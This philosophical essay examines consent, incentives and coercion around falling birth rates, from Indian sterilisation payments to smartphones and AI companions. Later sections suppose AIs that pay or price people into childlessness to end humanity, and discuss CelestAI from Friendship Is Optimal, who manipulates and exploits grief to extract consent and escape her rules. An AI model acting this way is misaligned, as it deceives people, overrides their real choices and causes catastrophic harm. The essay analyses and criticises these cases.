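The radio broadcasts in Burkina Faso mostly gave women better information. If a woman avoids contraception because of a false rumour about its effects on her body, a broadcast that corrects the rumour lets her do what she already wanted to do. This is closer to choice enhancement than to preference adjustment, even though it came over the radio, and it is hard to see what complaint she could have.

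In Brazil, novelas showed viewers another way to live, partly by accident. A typical novela follows four or five families, and scriptwriters keep each family small because viewers cannot keep track of too many characters. Several writers who were in political trouble with the military government did use their plots to spread ideas about freedom and women's independence, but they did not explicitly address family planning. So if a viewer in a remote town came to want two children instead of six, it is not clear that anyone had manipulated her.

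A woman who wants a smaller family after watching these dramas may have been misled, even if nobody told her anything false. In one focus group, Brazilian women chose pictures of small, rich, happy families to represent television and pictures of poor, unhappy families with more children to represent ordinary life. A viewer who concludes that having fewer children would make her family rich and happy is mistaken. But she may also have learned that a woman can have one child and a job and be content, which is true and important, and which a drama can show more vividly than a leaflet can. Researchers could find out which belief influenced her by explaining why the heroines have so few children and then asking whether she still wants a small family.

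The Tanzanian serial is the hardest of these cases because its makers were trying to change what listeners did. Hickey and colleagues think of such dramas as nudges, which make a choice more likely by triggering people's automatic responses but leave them free to choose otherwise. A drama might show a likeable character changing her mind about family size, or dwell on how hard life is for a couple with too many children too soon. The listener still has all the options she had before, at the same cost.

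Hickey and colleagues have several answers to the charge that using television dramas to promote small families is manipulative. Such dramas need not be covert or contain anything false, and people accept similar methods in advertising, in health campaigns and between friends. They also argue that the dramas may make people more autonomous, because most societies already push people towards having children through custom and tax breaks, and a push the other way helps to cancel this out. They admit that some campaigns would be wrong because they exaggerate, hide their sources or shame people with large families.

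The point about existing pressure is a good one, and the experiment in Burkina Faso supports it, since ordinary radio was pushing women away from contraception before any campaign began. But adding an opposite pressure doesn't necessarily help someone think more clearly. If a drama helps a woman, it does so by showing her a way of life that custom had hidden. That justification no longer applies in a country where most women already have one child or none and half the characters on television are contentedly childless, because another such drama would show them nothing new. A programme-maker who continued until births stopped could no longer claim to be correcting an imbalance.

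These dramas were also far too weak to do that. Even in Brazil, where one network dominated, the network's signal reduced births by about 5 per cent. The drop came soon after the signal arrived and then stayed about the same size, so decades of further episodes would not have kept lowering births.

### Paying people for sterilisation

India has relied heavily on payments. In the 1960s, officials gave cash, clothing and electronics to people who agreed to sterilisation or delayed having children, and to the intermediaries who recruited them. A recruiter paid per person has little reason to explain the operation well. Hickey and colleagues report that the programme took advantage of low literacy among the poorest and that doctors sterilised thousands of people without informed consent.

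India's sterilisation programme moved from payment to compulsion during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. Officials had quotas, and some withheld teachers' salaries until the teachers had brought in enough people for sterilisation. Surgeons carried out about 8 million sterilisations in 1976–77. The Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the programme.

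The mass sterilisation camps continued long after the Emergency, and most of the patients were women. In November 2014, at a camp in Chhattisgarh state, a single surgeon operated on 83 women in a few hours, and about a dozen women died. Each patient was due about 600 rupees, or roughly 10 dollars, and health workers earned a fee for bringing the women in. In 2016 India's Supreme Court told the government to end the camps within three years.

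These women were wronged by the production-line surgery, not only by the 600 rupees. A patient who agrees to an operation agrees to one performed with reasonable care, and they had not agreed to anything less. Hickey and colleagues think that better design could prevent much of this. Governments could publish what their programmes do, pay would-be parents instead of recruiters, and reward reversible steps, such as collecting a prescription for contraceptives or attending a class. These changes would help, but governments paid recruiters because it worked. Some evidence suggests that paying intermediaries lowers births more effectively than paying people directly, so a government in a hurry will be tempted to do it again.

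Project Prevention, an American charity, pays people addicted to drugs or alcohol 300 dollars if they are sterilised or start using long-term contraception, such as a coil or an implant. Barbara Harris founded it in California in 1997, after adopting four children of the same drug-addicted mother. Several thousand people have accepted the offer, most of them women. Harris argues that the payments spare children from being born to parents who cannot look after them.

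Nobody forces these women into a clinic, and they know what they will get, but a woman who needs money for drugs this afternoon may agree to something she would refuse after a month of treatment. A doctor can remove an implant when she recovers, but sterilisation will probably outlast the addiction that led her to accept it, so it should require much better evidence that she would still want it when sober.

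### Telling an offer from a threat

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what it is compared with. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick suggested comparing it with the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it would leave a person worse off than that for refusing, and an offer if it would leave her better off for accepting. But the "expected" course of events can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and says one morning that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the slave has a right to live. Nozick thought the slave's own preference between these two courses of events should decide, which makes the proposal a threat.

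In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive if refusing it would wrongly leave a person worse off than she has a right to be, and she has no reasonable choice but to accept. Suppose a man is drowning and a passing boat owner asks for 10,000 dollars to pull him out. If the boat owner has a duty to rescue him, he is threatening to withhold something he owes. If he has no such duty, he is making an offer, though a greedy one.

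Hickey and colleagues use a different baseline, taken from the bioethicist Robert Veatch. An incentive is positive if it would make people better off than they *believe* they are entitled to be, and negative if it would make them worse off than that. Hickey and colleagues accept that these beliefs may be unreasonable, so a negative incentive is not always coercive and a positive one can still be objectionable.

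In the 1970s, Singapore's government raised hospital delivery fees with each additional child, ended maternity leave for mothers who already had several children, and withdrew tax relief beyond the third child. These measures hardly affected rich families but burdened poor mothers and their children. Few people would say that a parent of four has a right to a tax break, so withdrawing one seems like ending a favour. But if a woman has a right to safe medical care in childbirth, charging her a fee she cannot pay is a threat to take away something she is entitled to, even though the government calls the fee an incentive.

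For this reason Hickey and colleagues favour "carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich". A poor family might get a payment for having fewer children, while a rich one would pay a tax on each additional child.

### What can be wrong with an offer

Hickey and colleagues give three answers to the worry about undue inducement, which is that even a real offer can be too tempting. First, people's wishes about children were never free of outside influence, since many governments already pay families to have them. Second, most people who accepted would not be worse off, because research suggests that having fewer children does not generally make people's lives worse. Third, autonomy isn't the only value, so preventing the harms of climate change may justify some loss of it.

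The point about welfare is the most useful of these, at least when people can change their minds later. The appeal to climate change may justify a policy on balance, but it doesn't make anyone's consent valid. An agent trying to end humanity also couldn't use this appeal, because it depends on protecting future people.

Exploitation is a separate complaint. Wertheimer understood it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argued that this can happen even when that person consents and both sides gain. A woman who takes 300 dollars from Project Prevention may be glad of the money and have wanted contraception anyway. Even if her consent was valid, she could still object that the terms were unfair because the charity used her desperation to get her agreement cheaply.

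If the charity paid 30,000 dollars, nobody could accuse it of buying her fertility cheaply, but she would find it much harder to think calmly about the operation. There may be no amount that satisfies both critics. Paying for a reversible method instead reduces the difficulty, because a mistake made in a moment of temptation would then do much less harm.

### An AI that pays everyone to stay childless

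Suppose a very rich AI openly explains its purpose and offers every adult $50,000 a year for as long as they have no children. Anyone who refuses keeps everything they already had, and anyone who accepts can change their mind at any time by giving up later payments.

The natural defence of this scheme is that it respects people's choices. A larger payment does not leave those who refuse it worse off. Someone who never wanted children gets a comfortable income without giving anything up, and someone who would rather have a family can still have one on her ordinary salary. A government that limited the payments to protect people from temptation would deny adults money they wanted because it didn't trust them to decide. On this view the scheme isn't exploitative either, because the AI pays far more than it would need to pay a desperate person.

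It would be a mistake, though, to assume that the money is a gift.

 

If machines have taken over most paid work, the AI's income may be what people used to earn as wages, and they may have a right to a share of it whether or not they have children. In that case, the AI is offering them money that is already theirs on condition that they stay childless, much as the slave owner offers his slave a day without a beating. Whether the contract is an offer or a threat can therefore depend on the economy in which it is made.

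Suppose that the money really is the AI's own. A problem remains because everyone receives the offer at once. Imagine that a typical person values the payments over her lifetime at 500, having a child at 400, and living in a world that still has young people in it at 300. She can't control what everybody else does, so whatever they choose, accepting leaves her 100 better off (500 − 400). Everyone therefore accepts, and the young people disappear. Each person ends up at

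500 − 400 − 300 = −200,

which is worse than if the AI had never made the offer. Nobody has misunderstood her own contract or acted irrationally. Each person agreed to her own childlessness at a price she liked, but nobody asked her whether she would accept everyone else's.

People who take the money don't wrong their neighbours, because they don't owe their neighbours a child. The AI's position is different because it makes all the offers and can foresee their combined effect. A person could reasonably reject a principle that let a single payer pay a whole generation not to have children without first asking that generation whether it wanted this. The AI could meet the objection by holding a vote before it made any offers, or by limiting the number of contracts. Some people would then not get the money, but that seems a weaker complaint than having to grow old in a world without young people.

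This reply depends on how much people value the payments. If they valued them at 800, each person would be 100 better off after everyone had accepted (800 − 400 − 300), provided that machines kept producing things to buy. Those who accepted would then have little to complain about. Those who refused would still lose the 300 and receive nothing. The AI could compensate them too, but they have already shown that they don't consider money a fair exchange for children, and they might not consider it a fair exchange for the company their existing children would lose.

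A flat payment would also affect people unequally. An extra 50,000 dollars a year could change a farm worker's life, while a millionaire might not notice it. Births would fall most among the poor, and the next generation would come largely from rich families and from people whose convictions no payment could change. An AI trying to end humanity would have to offer those people something other than money.

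### An AI that buys what families need

D'Alessandro imagines an AI that buys up resources without paying anyone to stay childless. It buys farmland, housing and power stations from willing sellers at prices they are happy with, then charges a great deal for what these produce.

Suppose a couple earn 60,000 dollars a year. Their own food, rent and heating cost 30,000, and each child would cost another 15,000, so they can just afford two. The AI raises prices by 60 per cent. Their own needs now cost 48,000, which leaves 12,000, and a child would cost 24,000. They decide not to have children. The AI has never mentioned children to them, and if they asked, it could truthfully say they were free to have as many as they liked.

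If we compare each sale with what would happen without it, the AI only makes offers, because a couple who buy its bread are better off than a couple who go hungry. But the couple need the AI's bread only because it bought the farms. A man who bought every well in a desert town could say the same about each glass of water he sold. To judge what he is doing, we have to compare the townspeople's situation with how they stood before he bought the wells, or with what they have a right to.

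Nozick defended very strong property rights, but he thought that nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. D'Alessandro notes that many libertarians agree that property rights must give way in some cases, such as when a monopolist takes all of a scarce vital resource. But he thinks it is unclear which principle would prevent catastrophes while still protecting a strong right of self-ownership.

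A theory based on claims can explain the limit more easily. The farmers who sold their land consented, but they could waive only their own claims to it, not any claims their neighbours may have to the means of living and raising a family. As in the town where nearly everyone stopped having children, a couple who want a family plausibly have some claim to those means. If so, the AI's prices leave them worse off than they are entitled to be, and they have no reasonable alternative to paying. That meets Wertheimer's conditions for coercion, even though the AI has made no threat.

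The AI's prices also depend on the threat of force. If the couple took grain from the AI's fields without paying, the police would stop them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people who lack money are unfree because others may use force to keep them from what they cannot pay for. Every shop relies on the same threat, so this does not show that the AI is doing anything unusual. But calling the arrangement peaceful assumes that the AI has a right to the land.

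The AI's pricing is coercive in a way that most landlords' rents are not, although high rents also put people off having children. Most landlords own a small part of the housing and have no interest in whether their tenants become parents. Competition limits what they can charge, and a tenant can move. The AI controls nearly everything the couple could turn to, and it set its prices in order to keep them childless. That purpose makes "coercion" a better word than "hardship", but the couple's claim to affordable food does not depend on it. If an AI charged the same prices only for profit, they would have just as good a reason to demand that it stop.

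Neither AI could cite the couple's childlessness as consent to the end of humanity. The couple agreed only to pay the price of bread, and they would have had two children if that price had been lower.

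## Smartphones and AI companions as substitutes for family life

People can also stop having children simply because they prefer to spend their time on something else, without anyone arguing with them, paying them or raising the prices they face. Two teams of economists argued in 2026 that smartphones have already had this effect, and AI companions might have a stronger one.

### The iPhone and American births

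From 1980 to 2007, between 65 and 70 babies were born each year in the United States for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. By 2024 the figure was 54. Economists first blamed the recession that began in late 2007, but births kept falling long after it ended.

Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, examined whether the iPhone, the first modern smartphone, affected births. From June 2007 until February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with a contract from the phone company AT&T, and it was of little use outside AT&T's mobile broadband coverage. They compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 counties where it covered fewer than 10 per cent. Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0 per cent in the well-covered counties and by 13.8 per cent in the others.

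The phone can't account for all of that difference, because the well-covered counties were also much more urban. Myers and Hooper therefore made the comparison fairer in two ways. Both give more weight to uncovered counties that resemble the covered ones, the first in race, politics and the share of people living in towns, and the second in the direction births were already moving before 2007.

| Mother's age | Effect on births, matching on population | Effect on births, matching on earlier trend |
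|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% | −1.3% |

These estimates imply that the iPhone accounts for 33 to 52 per cent of the national fall in fertility from 2007 to 2011. They don't directly measure its effect in later years, when most of the overall fall took place.

Myers and Hooper also ran placebo checks, which look for an effect where there should be none. Verizon and Sprint had good networks in 2008 and 2009 but no iPhone, and they sold no Android phones until late 2009. Myers and Hooper report that coverage by either company made no difference to births among women under 25 in those years. By 2011, when both had been selling Android phones for over a year, teenage births were about 3 per cent lower where Verizon had coverage and 8 per cent lower where Sprint did. This is probably the best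 evidence in the paper, because it suggests that the phones mattered and not just network coverage.

### Whether the recession did it

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (2026), the demographer Jennifer Dowd is not convinced by the comparison between counties with good AT&T coverage and those without. She points out that AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. Median household income was about $74,000 in the well-covered counties and $56,300 in the others. The housing crash also hit cities especially hard, just as the iPhone was spreading. If the crash reduced births more in cities, the comparison would wrongly attribute the recession's effect to the iPhone.

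Few uncovered counties resemble the covered ones, so the population-matching method in effect relies on only 77 uncovered counties. Dowd also reads the placebo checks less favourably than Myers and Hooper do. When they pretended that the iPhone had arrived a few years early, the population-matching method found a larger "effect" in five of the six age groups than the real one in 2008. In 2008 and 2009, when Verizon had neither the iPhone nor, for most of that time, Android phones, Verizon coverage was associated with fewer births among women aged 25 to 39. Dowd thinks Sprint coverage was also associated with fewer births at ages 20 to 24, where Myers and Hooper report no effect.

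Her other objection is that hardly anyone had an iPhone. Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026) puts ownership at 1.6 per cent of American adults in 2008 and 5.5 per cent in 2010. Yet Myers and Hooper found about 6 per cent fewer teenage births even when they looked only at 2008 and 2009. Most of those pregnancies would have begun before 2009. If 1.6 per cent of each sex owned an iPhone and people paired up at random, about 3 per cent of couples would have included an owner (1 − 0.984² ≈ 0.03). Even if none of those couples had a baby, births would have fallen by only about 3 per cent.

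To reach 6 per cent, iPhones would have to have been much more common among teenagers than among adults, which seems unlikely for a phone that cost $499 at launch, plus a contract. Otherwise they must have affected many people who did not own one. Myers and Hooper think they did. If a few people stay at home with their phones and a party never takes place, guests without phones don't meet each other either. But only one adult in sixty owned an iPhone, so this would have had to happen very often.

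Myers had anticipated the point about the recession, telling CBS News in *America's birth rate has plunged. Are smartphones to blame?* that the effect remained after she controlled for economic and demographic differences. She also said, "We're not saying it's all the iPhone." In July, after Dowd's article, ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) restated the researchers' case in the first person, without mentioning Dowd, and relied on the Verizon and Sprint results. Those results answer the objection that good coverage alone lowers births, but they don't rule out the recession, which may have affected AT&T's territory differently from its rivals'. Dowd suggests running the same comparison on home foreclosures. If AT&T coverage also appeared to cause foreclosures, the method would be picking up the recession. Until someone does this, it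 seems reasonable to believe that smartphones lowered births somewhat and to doubt that the iPhone caused a third to a half of the fall by 2011.

### A model of friendship and phones

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, approach the question with a mathematical model of how people spend their time. Phones make it almost free to keep up many slight acquaintances, but a close relationship still takes hours in the same room. In the model, each person has a stock of closeness, D, which loses 15 per cent of its value every year and grows only with the time, h, that the person puts into close relationships:

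D this year = 0.85 × D last year + h.

The chance of having a child rises with closeness, though by less and less:

chance = 1 − e^(−D/10).

In the model, as phones get better and cheaper, time spent on things other than close relationships becomes more enjoyable, so people put less time into those relationships. Average closeness falls from 4.06 in 2007 to 3.18 in 2024. The formula then gives a chance of 33 per cent in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2024. The units of closeness are arbitrary, but the fall in the chance, about 18 per cent, is close to the actual fall in the number of children per American adult aged 25 to 44, from 1.31 to 1.06.

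Hudson and Moscoso Boedo then consider a scenario in which the price of phones, relative to wages and adjusted for quality, never fell below its 2007 level. The number of children per adult still falls in this scenario, but only to 1.17. The difference is 43 per cent of the actual decline.

This figure depends heavily on what the model leaves out. It omits housing costs, contraception and changes in women's wages, so it attributes even the remaining decline mostly to phones, through the improvements made before 2007. The model's close fit to American data is also weak evidence for it, because Hudson and Moscoso Boedo chose its five adjustable numbers to fit six facts about the United States.

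Other countries provide a better test of the model. Across the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the median total fertility rate fell from 1.71 in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023. South Korea's was lowest, at 0.72. The model predicts a fall of 17.8 per cent for the typical member, close to the actual 18.7 per cent. But because phones became cheaper everywhere, it predicts much the same fall in every country, whereas fertility fell by 43 per cent in South Korea and rose by 17 per cent in Hungary and Slovakia. The predicted fall also comes too early. For the OECD as a whole, the model predicts a fall of 17.3 per cent by 2019, but the actual fall was 10.8 per cent.

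Hudson and Moscoso Boedo have stronger evidence about teenagers. Hilly American counties got fast connections later because cables and phone masts cost more to install on rugged land, which had little to do with the teenagers living there. Teenage births fell less in those counties. There is no comparable evidence for women over 30, whose decisions would matter most if people were giving up planned families.

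### What is known about AI companions

Smartphones take up time that people might otherwise spend meeting a partner. AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or lover, could also provide some of what people want from a partner.

Surveys suggest that many people already confide in AI. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) cites a figure from a counselling practice that 28 per cent of Americans said they had an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI. Given its source and the many meanings of "intimate", this figure is a poor guide to how many people have anything like an AI girlfriend. In China, the research institute of the technology company Tencent surveyed people aged 18 to 40 in April 2026. More than 70 per cent of users reported an emotional connection with an AI companion. For things that are difficult to talk about, 56 per cent turned to AI and 14.4 per cent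 preferred a person.

EPPC's *The Impacts of Digital Technology on Human Relationships* (2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers. About 30 per cent found talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to people, and a third had chosen to discuss something important with AI instead of a person.

None of this shows that AI companions replace partners. A shy man who practices conversation with a chatbot may be more likely to go on a date.

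*Digital Desire*, by Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi, reviews 32 studies of relationships with AI. Most participants were in their twenties and thirties. Users described comfort and relief from stress, and socially anxious users also described support. But users also reported dependence, withdrawal from other people and less interest in human romance. Many wanted to have children with their AI partner, and some said the partner was pregnant. These users still seem to want a family, though an AI companion can't give them one.

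On births, Grace and colleagues say only that such changes may plausibly delay partnerships and make conception less likely, and they call for studies that follow people over time. Most of the evidence comes from people who already use companions, and some of them may have downloaded one only after giving up on dating. EPPC mentions a randomised trial in which frequent chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, but lonely people may use chatbots more. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each person uses a companion, then wait years to see who has children.

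Some of the loudest warnings come from organisations that want more people to marry and have children. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) in Washington wants lawmakers to keep AI companions away from under-18s and has written a model bill for American states. The Institute for Family Studies published *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* by Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates. He expects AI to lower births by taking young men's jobs and keeping young people entertained at home. But he admits that the outcome is uncertain, and he lists ways AI might help, such as better matchmaking and robots that share the housework. These groups' aims don't make their figures wrong, but most of the figures are second-hand, and EPPC draws firmer conclusions from them than Grace and colleagues do.

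### China's rules on companions

China introduced rules on companion chatbots in July 2026. According to UTS, companies must disable features that draw users into emotional dependence, and they may not encourage exclusive virtual relationships or urge users to withdraw from real ones. As UTS describes them, the rules restrict companies, not users, so a man may still think of a chatbot as his girlfriend.

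UTS presents the rules as China's "fix" for its falling population, but it quotes no official who gives that reason, so the birth-rate motive is the writer's interpretation. It is a plausible one, since the population shrank for the fourth year running in 2025 and annual births have nearly halved since 2016. However, a government concerned only about loneliness or addiction could have written the same prohibitions.

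### How long humanity would take to disappear

Even very low fertility takes a long time to end a species. At a total fertility rate of F, each generation is F ÷ 2.1 times as large as the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, the population after n generations is

8 billion × (F ÷ 2.1)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the OECD median of 1.44 and to South Korea's 0.72, with 30 years to a generation.

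| Generations | Years | Population at 1.44 | Population at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 1.2 billion | 38 million |
| 10 | 300 | 184 million | 180,000 |
| 15 | 450 | 28 million | 850 |
| 20 | 600 | 4.2 million | – |
| 30 | 900 | 97,000 | – |
| 42 | 1,260 | about 1,000 | – |

At 1.44, humanity falls to about 1,000 people after 42 generations. At 0.72 it takes about 15.

The calculation assumes that fertility never changes, that people live no longer than they do now, and that 2.1 remains the replacement rate even when there are too few people to run a hospital. Its least realistic assumption is that no group keeps a higher birth rate. Even a small group that did could keep humanity going. Hess notes that the Amish have the highest fertility in the United States, and that fertility is highest in the Amish groups that avoid phones completely. A substitute for family life affects only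 people who use it, so the groups that kept having more children would be the ones it affected least.

In one respect, AI companions could end humanity more easily than anti-natalist arguments could, because nobody would have to persuade each new generation not to have children as long as people enjoyed the companions and could still buy them.

### What people agree to when they stay in

Suppose Marcus is 25 and would like to have a family one day. Each evening he goes out, he has a 1 in 500 chance of meeting someone he would settle down with. If he goes out 100 evenings a year for ten years, his chance of meeting at least one such person is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If he instead stays in with an AI companion on four of every five of those evenings, his chance falls to about 33 per cent (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰).

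Marcus is right each time to think that one more pleasant evening barely reduces his chance of having a family. But the 800 evenings he agreed to reduce it by 53 points in total. He never decided to accept that loss, and he might have refused if anyone had put it to him that way. ProMarket suggests that phones work like this. They make the alternative to relationships a little easier a few hundred times a day, without anyone deciding against relationships.

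*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) models teenagers as wanting to be where their peers are. As phones get cheaper, a few start to prefer staying home. This makes going out less fun for the rest, so more of them stay home too, until nearly everyone does.

This might happen with AI companions in a group of five friends who meet every Friday. The evening is worth 10 to each of them if everyone comes, and 2 less for each friend who is missing. An evening at home with a companion is worth 11 to Ada, 9 to Ben, 7 to Cleo, 5 to Dev and 3 to Eve. Ada stays home because 11 is more than 10. Going out is now worth only 8 to the others, so Ben stays home too. That lowers it to 6, so Cleo stays home, and then to 4, so Dev does as well. Eve also stays home, because going out alone would be worth only 2 to her.

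Everyone has chosen freely and sensibly, yet four of the five are worse off than before their AI companions arrived. Eve agreed to stay in once there was nobody to meet, but she never agreed to end the Friday meetings.

Individual consents don't add up to collective consent to extinction, because a person can waive only her own claims. If eight billion people each agree to spend tonight with an AI companion, none of them has thereby agreed that humanity should end. To find out whether they accept extinction, someone would have to ask them, and they might well vote against it even though their choices were leading to it.

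It is less clear that the lack of collective consent matters on a rights-based view. Ada doesn't owe her friends her company, so she doesn't need their permission to stay in, and Marcus doesn't owe anyone a child. If a town's readers order their books online and the local bookshop closes, they haven't violated anyone's rights, even though none of them voted to close it and most may be sorry. Humanity could end in the same way, through billions of individually permissible choices. The lack of collective consent would be a reason to hold a vote while there was still time, but it would not by itself make those choices add up to a wrong.

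### Intended and foreseen effects

Sellers of AI companions may be in a different position from their users. Suppose three companies offer an identical companion at the same price. The first does not know that the product affects births. The second has an internal study showing that its customers have a third fewer children, and keeps selling it. The third belongs to an AI that designed the companion to end humanity.

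Many deontologists accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine to relieve her pain, knowing it could shorten her life, but not in order to kill her. The good the doctor does must also be important enough to justify the risk. On this view, the third company may be acting wrongly even if the second is not.

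The doctrine applies only if the company intended a harm, though. If a customer never wanted children and loves her companion, it is hard to say what harm the third company intended to *her*. It did intend to harm Marcus, because its plan could succeed only if his failed. In the case of the other customers, it intended the loss of humanity, which is not a harm to any particular customer.

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argued that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the agent's motive. Marcus loses the same evenings whichever company he buys from. Scanlon seems mostly right, but the third company's aim still matters for two practical reasons. The company has to hide that aim from customers who would want to know it, which casts doubt on their consent. The aim also affects what the company will do next. If an update made users more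 likely to go out and meet people, the second company would keep selling it as long as it made money, but the third would withdraw it.

The second company is also at fault. Its customers don't know that people who use the companion every night tend to have fewer children. The company does, much as a drug company knows about side effects, and it should tell them. Customers who keep using the companion after reading that have a much better idea of what they are choosing.

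Phone makers probably didn't foresee, at least in 2007, that their product might reduce births. ProMarket describes the phone as engineered to hold people's attention, so the long evenings spent on it were intended, but it describes the effect on births as an accident. Designers of AI companions can't claim the same ignorance now, although the evidence so far would justify only a cautious warning.

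### Choices people would not endorse

A woman picks up her phone at nine to answer one message and puts it down at midnight. She kept choosing to look at it, but she would not have chosen to spend the evening that way. Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A smoker who wishes he had no desire for cigarettes wants them but does not want to want them.

The smartphone studies mostly concern births that women would not have chosen. Myers and Hooper think smartphones lowered births largely by reducing unintended births among the young. Reason's *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Still Doesn't Hold Up* (2026) therefore asks whether alarm is the right response, even if the findings are correct. A girl who does not become pregnant at 17 because she stayed in or read about contraception on her phone will usually be glad of it at 30.

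Smartphones may also have harmed teenagers. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility* uses the same comparison between hilly and flat counties to study suicide, and finds that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage was associated with 2.7 to 4.0 more teenage suicides per 100,000, against an average of 13.9. If that is right, phones did not simply offer teenagers something better than one another's company.

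Marcus is the more worrying case, because he wanted children. Suppose he is 45, alone with his AI companion, and wishes he had gone out more. His regret doesn't show that his consent was invalid, any more than it would if he had spent those years on a failed novel. People can meet every condition for valid consent and still choose badly. But if the companion pleaded with him whenever he tried to go out, his freedom to leave is doubtful.

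If a man is perfectly content with an AI companion instead of a family, his contentment doesn't prove that he chose well, because the companion may have changed what he wants. Parents are in a similar position, since having a child changes people so much that a father who can't imagine life without his daughter isn't an impartial judge of his choice either.

The app could ask Marcus on the first day how many evenings a week he wants to spend with it, remind him when he goes over, and let him log off without urging him to stay. That would be better than arguing when he is 45 about whether he chose this. Someone who then chose to spend every evening with his companion for twenty years would be much harder to call a victim.

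### Whether restricting companions would violate autonomy

A complete ban on AI companions would take something valuable from people who have few alternatives. An 80-year-old widower who talks to a companion every night isn't using it as a substitute for having children. Even if the user were a man of 30, a state that took away his companion to get him to father children would be using his loneliness as a tool of population policy. He has a strong claim to decide whom or what he talks to in his own home.

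Narrower rules are easier to defend. Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which stops people from doing what they have not really chosen, from hard paternalism, which overrides their real choices. A rule against chatbots that plead with users to stay is soft because it protects users' ability to leave. An age limit like the one EPPC wants is also soft, because a 14-year-old boy is not yet competent to judge what he might be giving up, but adults may have to prove their age. China's rule against encouraging exclusive relationships goes a little further. Some adults may want a companion that asks them to be faithful, and the rule denies them that option even if they understand the risks.

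If China's real motive is to raise the birth rate, the rule is no worse for users today than the same rule with a kinder motive. But as with the third company, the motive helps predict what the government will do next. A government that wants more births may go on to restrict contraception if the chatbot rule doesn't raise the birth rate, whereas one that wants people to depend less on chatbots can stop once they do.

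Another argument for restriction isn't paternalistic. Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eve would all rather have their Fridays back, and would vote four to one for a law that switched companions off for the evening. Ada is better off at home, so they would be using the law to get her company, which she doesn't owe them, rather than to protect her from herself. The four can't just meet without her, because if Ada stays in, Ben prefers to stay in too, and the group stops meeting, as it did before.

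They could instead make going out better. If the town opened a cheap café that made a full Friday worth 12 to each of them, Ada and everyone else would come because they wanted to.

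## An invitation to be uploaded

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story that a writer known as Iceman published online in 2012, an AI offers people a permanent life inside a computer game. Moving them there destroys their bodies, so they cannot go back, whereas a man who has spent twenty years of evenings with an AI companion can still log off. The AI may upload only people who agree. Nearly everyone does, and a few decades later the human species is extinct.

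The game takes place in the world of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The game's creator, Hanna, gives CelestAI, the AI that runs it, the single goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI then invents a way to turn a brain into software. She can satisfy people far more fully inside the game, where she controls everything, so she sets out to bring everyone in. Hanna's rules forbid CelestAI to upload people without their consent or to coerce them directly. But according to the *Friendship is Optimal* page on TV Tropes, a website where fans analyse fiction, the consent does not have to be informed, and repeating the right words is enough even if the person is in no fit state to decide.

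CelestAI threatens nobody. She tells David, a lonely young man, that women his age chase "bad boys" and that he has no chance with them, while a pony in the game already adores him. Lars, who works for the games company and despises ponies, gets drunk on one virtual beer at one of her centres, apparently because she has put alcohol into his blood. Rachel, a young girl, runs away from an abusive mother and uploads at another centre. By the standards of the kidney case, Rachel is too young to be competent, Lars is too drunk, and David has heard only what was likely to move him. Lars objects that arranging events so that people upload is coercion, and CelestAI replies that it doesn't meet the definition in her program.

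Life gets worse for those who refuse, as people in essential jobs leave for the game. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, where readers work out the story's implications, notes that CelestAI lets a man die when she could have given him medical aid. It also notes that she never stops asking, and that a yes shouted in anger would count. The last man on Earth refuses until he dies. CelestAI then takes apart the planet and everything still living on it for computing material, without ever having broken Hanna's rule.

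According to the essay *MLP*, readers split about evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, and a typical reaction was that its world would be hell but still better than the present one. These readers disagree about the result, but even someone who would love to live in the game can object to how CelestAI got Lars there.

### Why the rule produces the yes

CelestAI's goal gives her no reason to accept a refusal, so she treats the consent rule only as an obstacle and looks for the easiest way past it. Surgeons also need consent, but most can accept a refusal because they have other patients and could lose their licence for operating without consent.

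Suppose an AI like her can approach a woman in three ways. If it explains everything and gives her a month to think, she has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. If it leaves out the doubts about whether she will survive, the chance is 45 per cent. If it waits until the week after her husband's funeral, the chance is 70 per cent. Hanna's rule treats her agreement the same way in all three cases, so the AI waits for the funeral. It exploits her grief because the rule allows this and doing so serves its goal, even though nobody programmed it to. A cleverer AI would find even more effective methods.

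The rule is also lopsided, because a yes is final and a no lasts only until the next time she asks. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in 1,000 that the woman will be tired, angry or drunk enough to say the words. If the AI asks every day for ten years, the chance that she says them at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

She might refuse 3,000 times, mean it every time, and still end up in the game.

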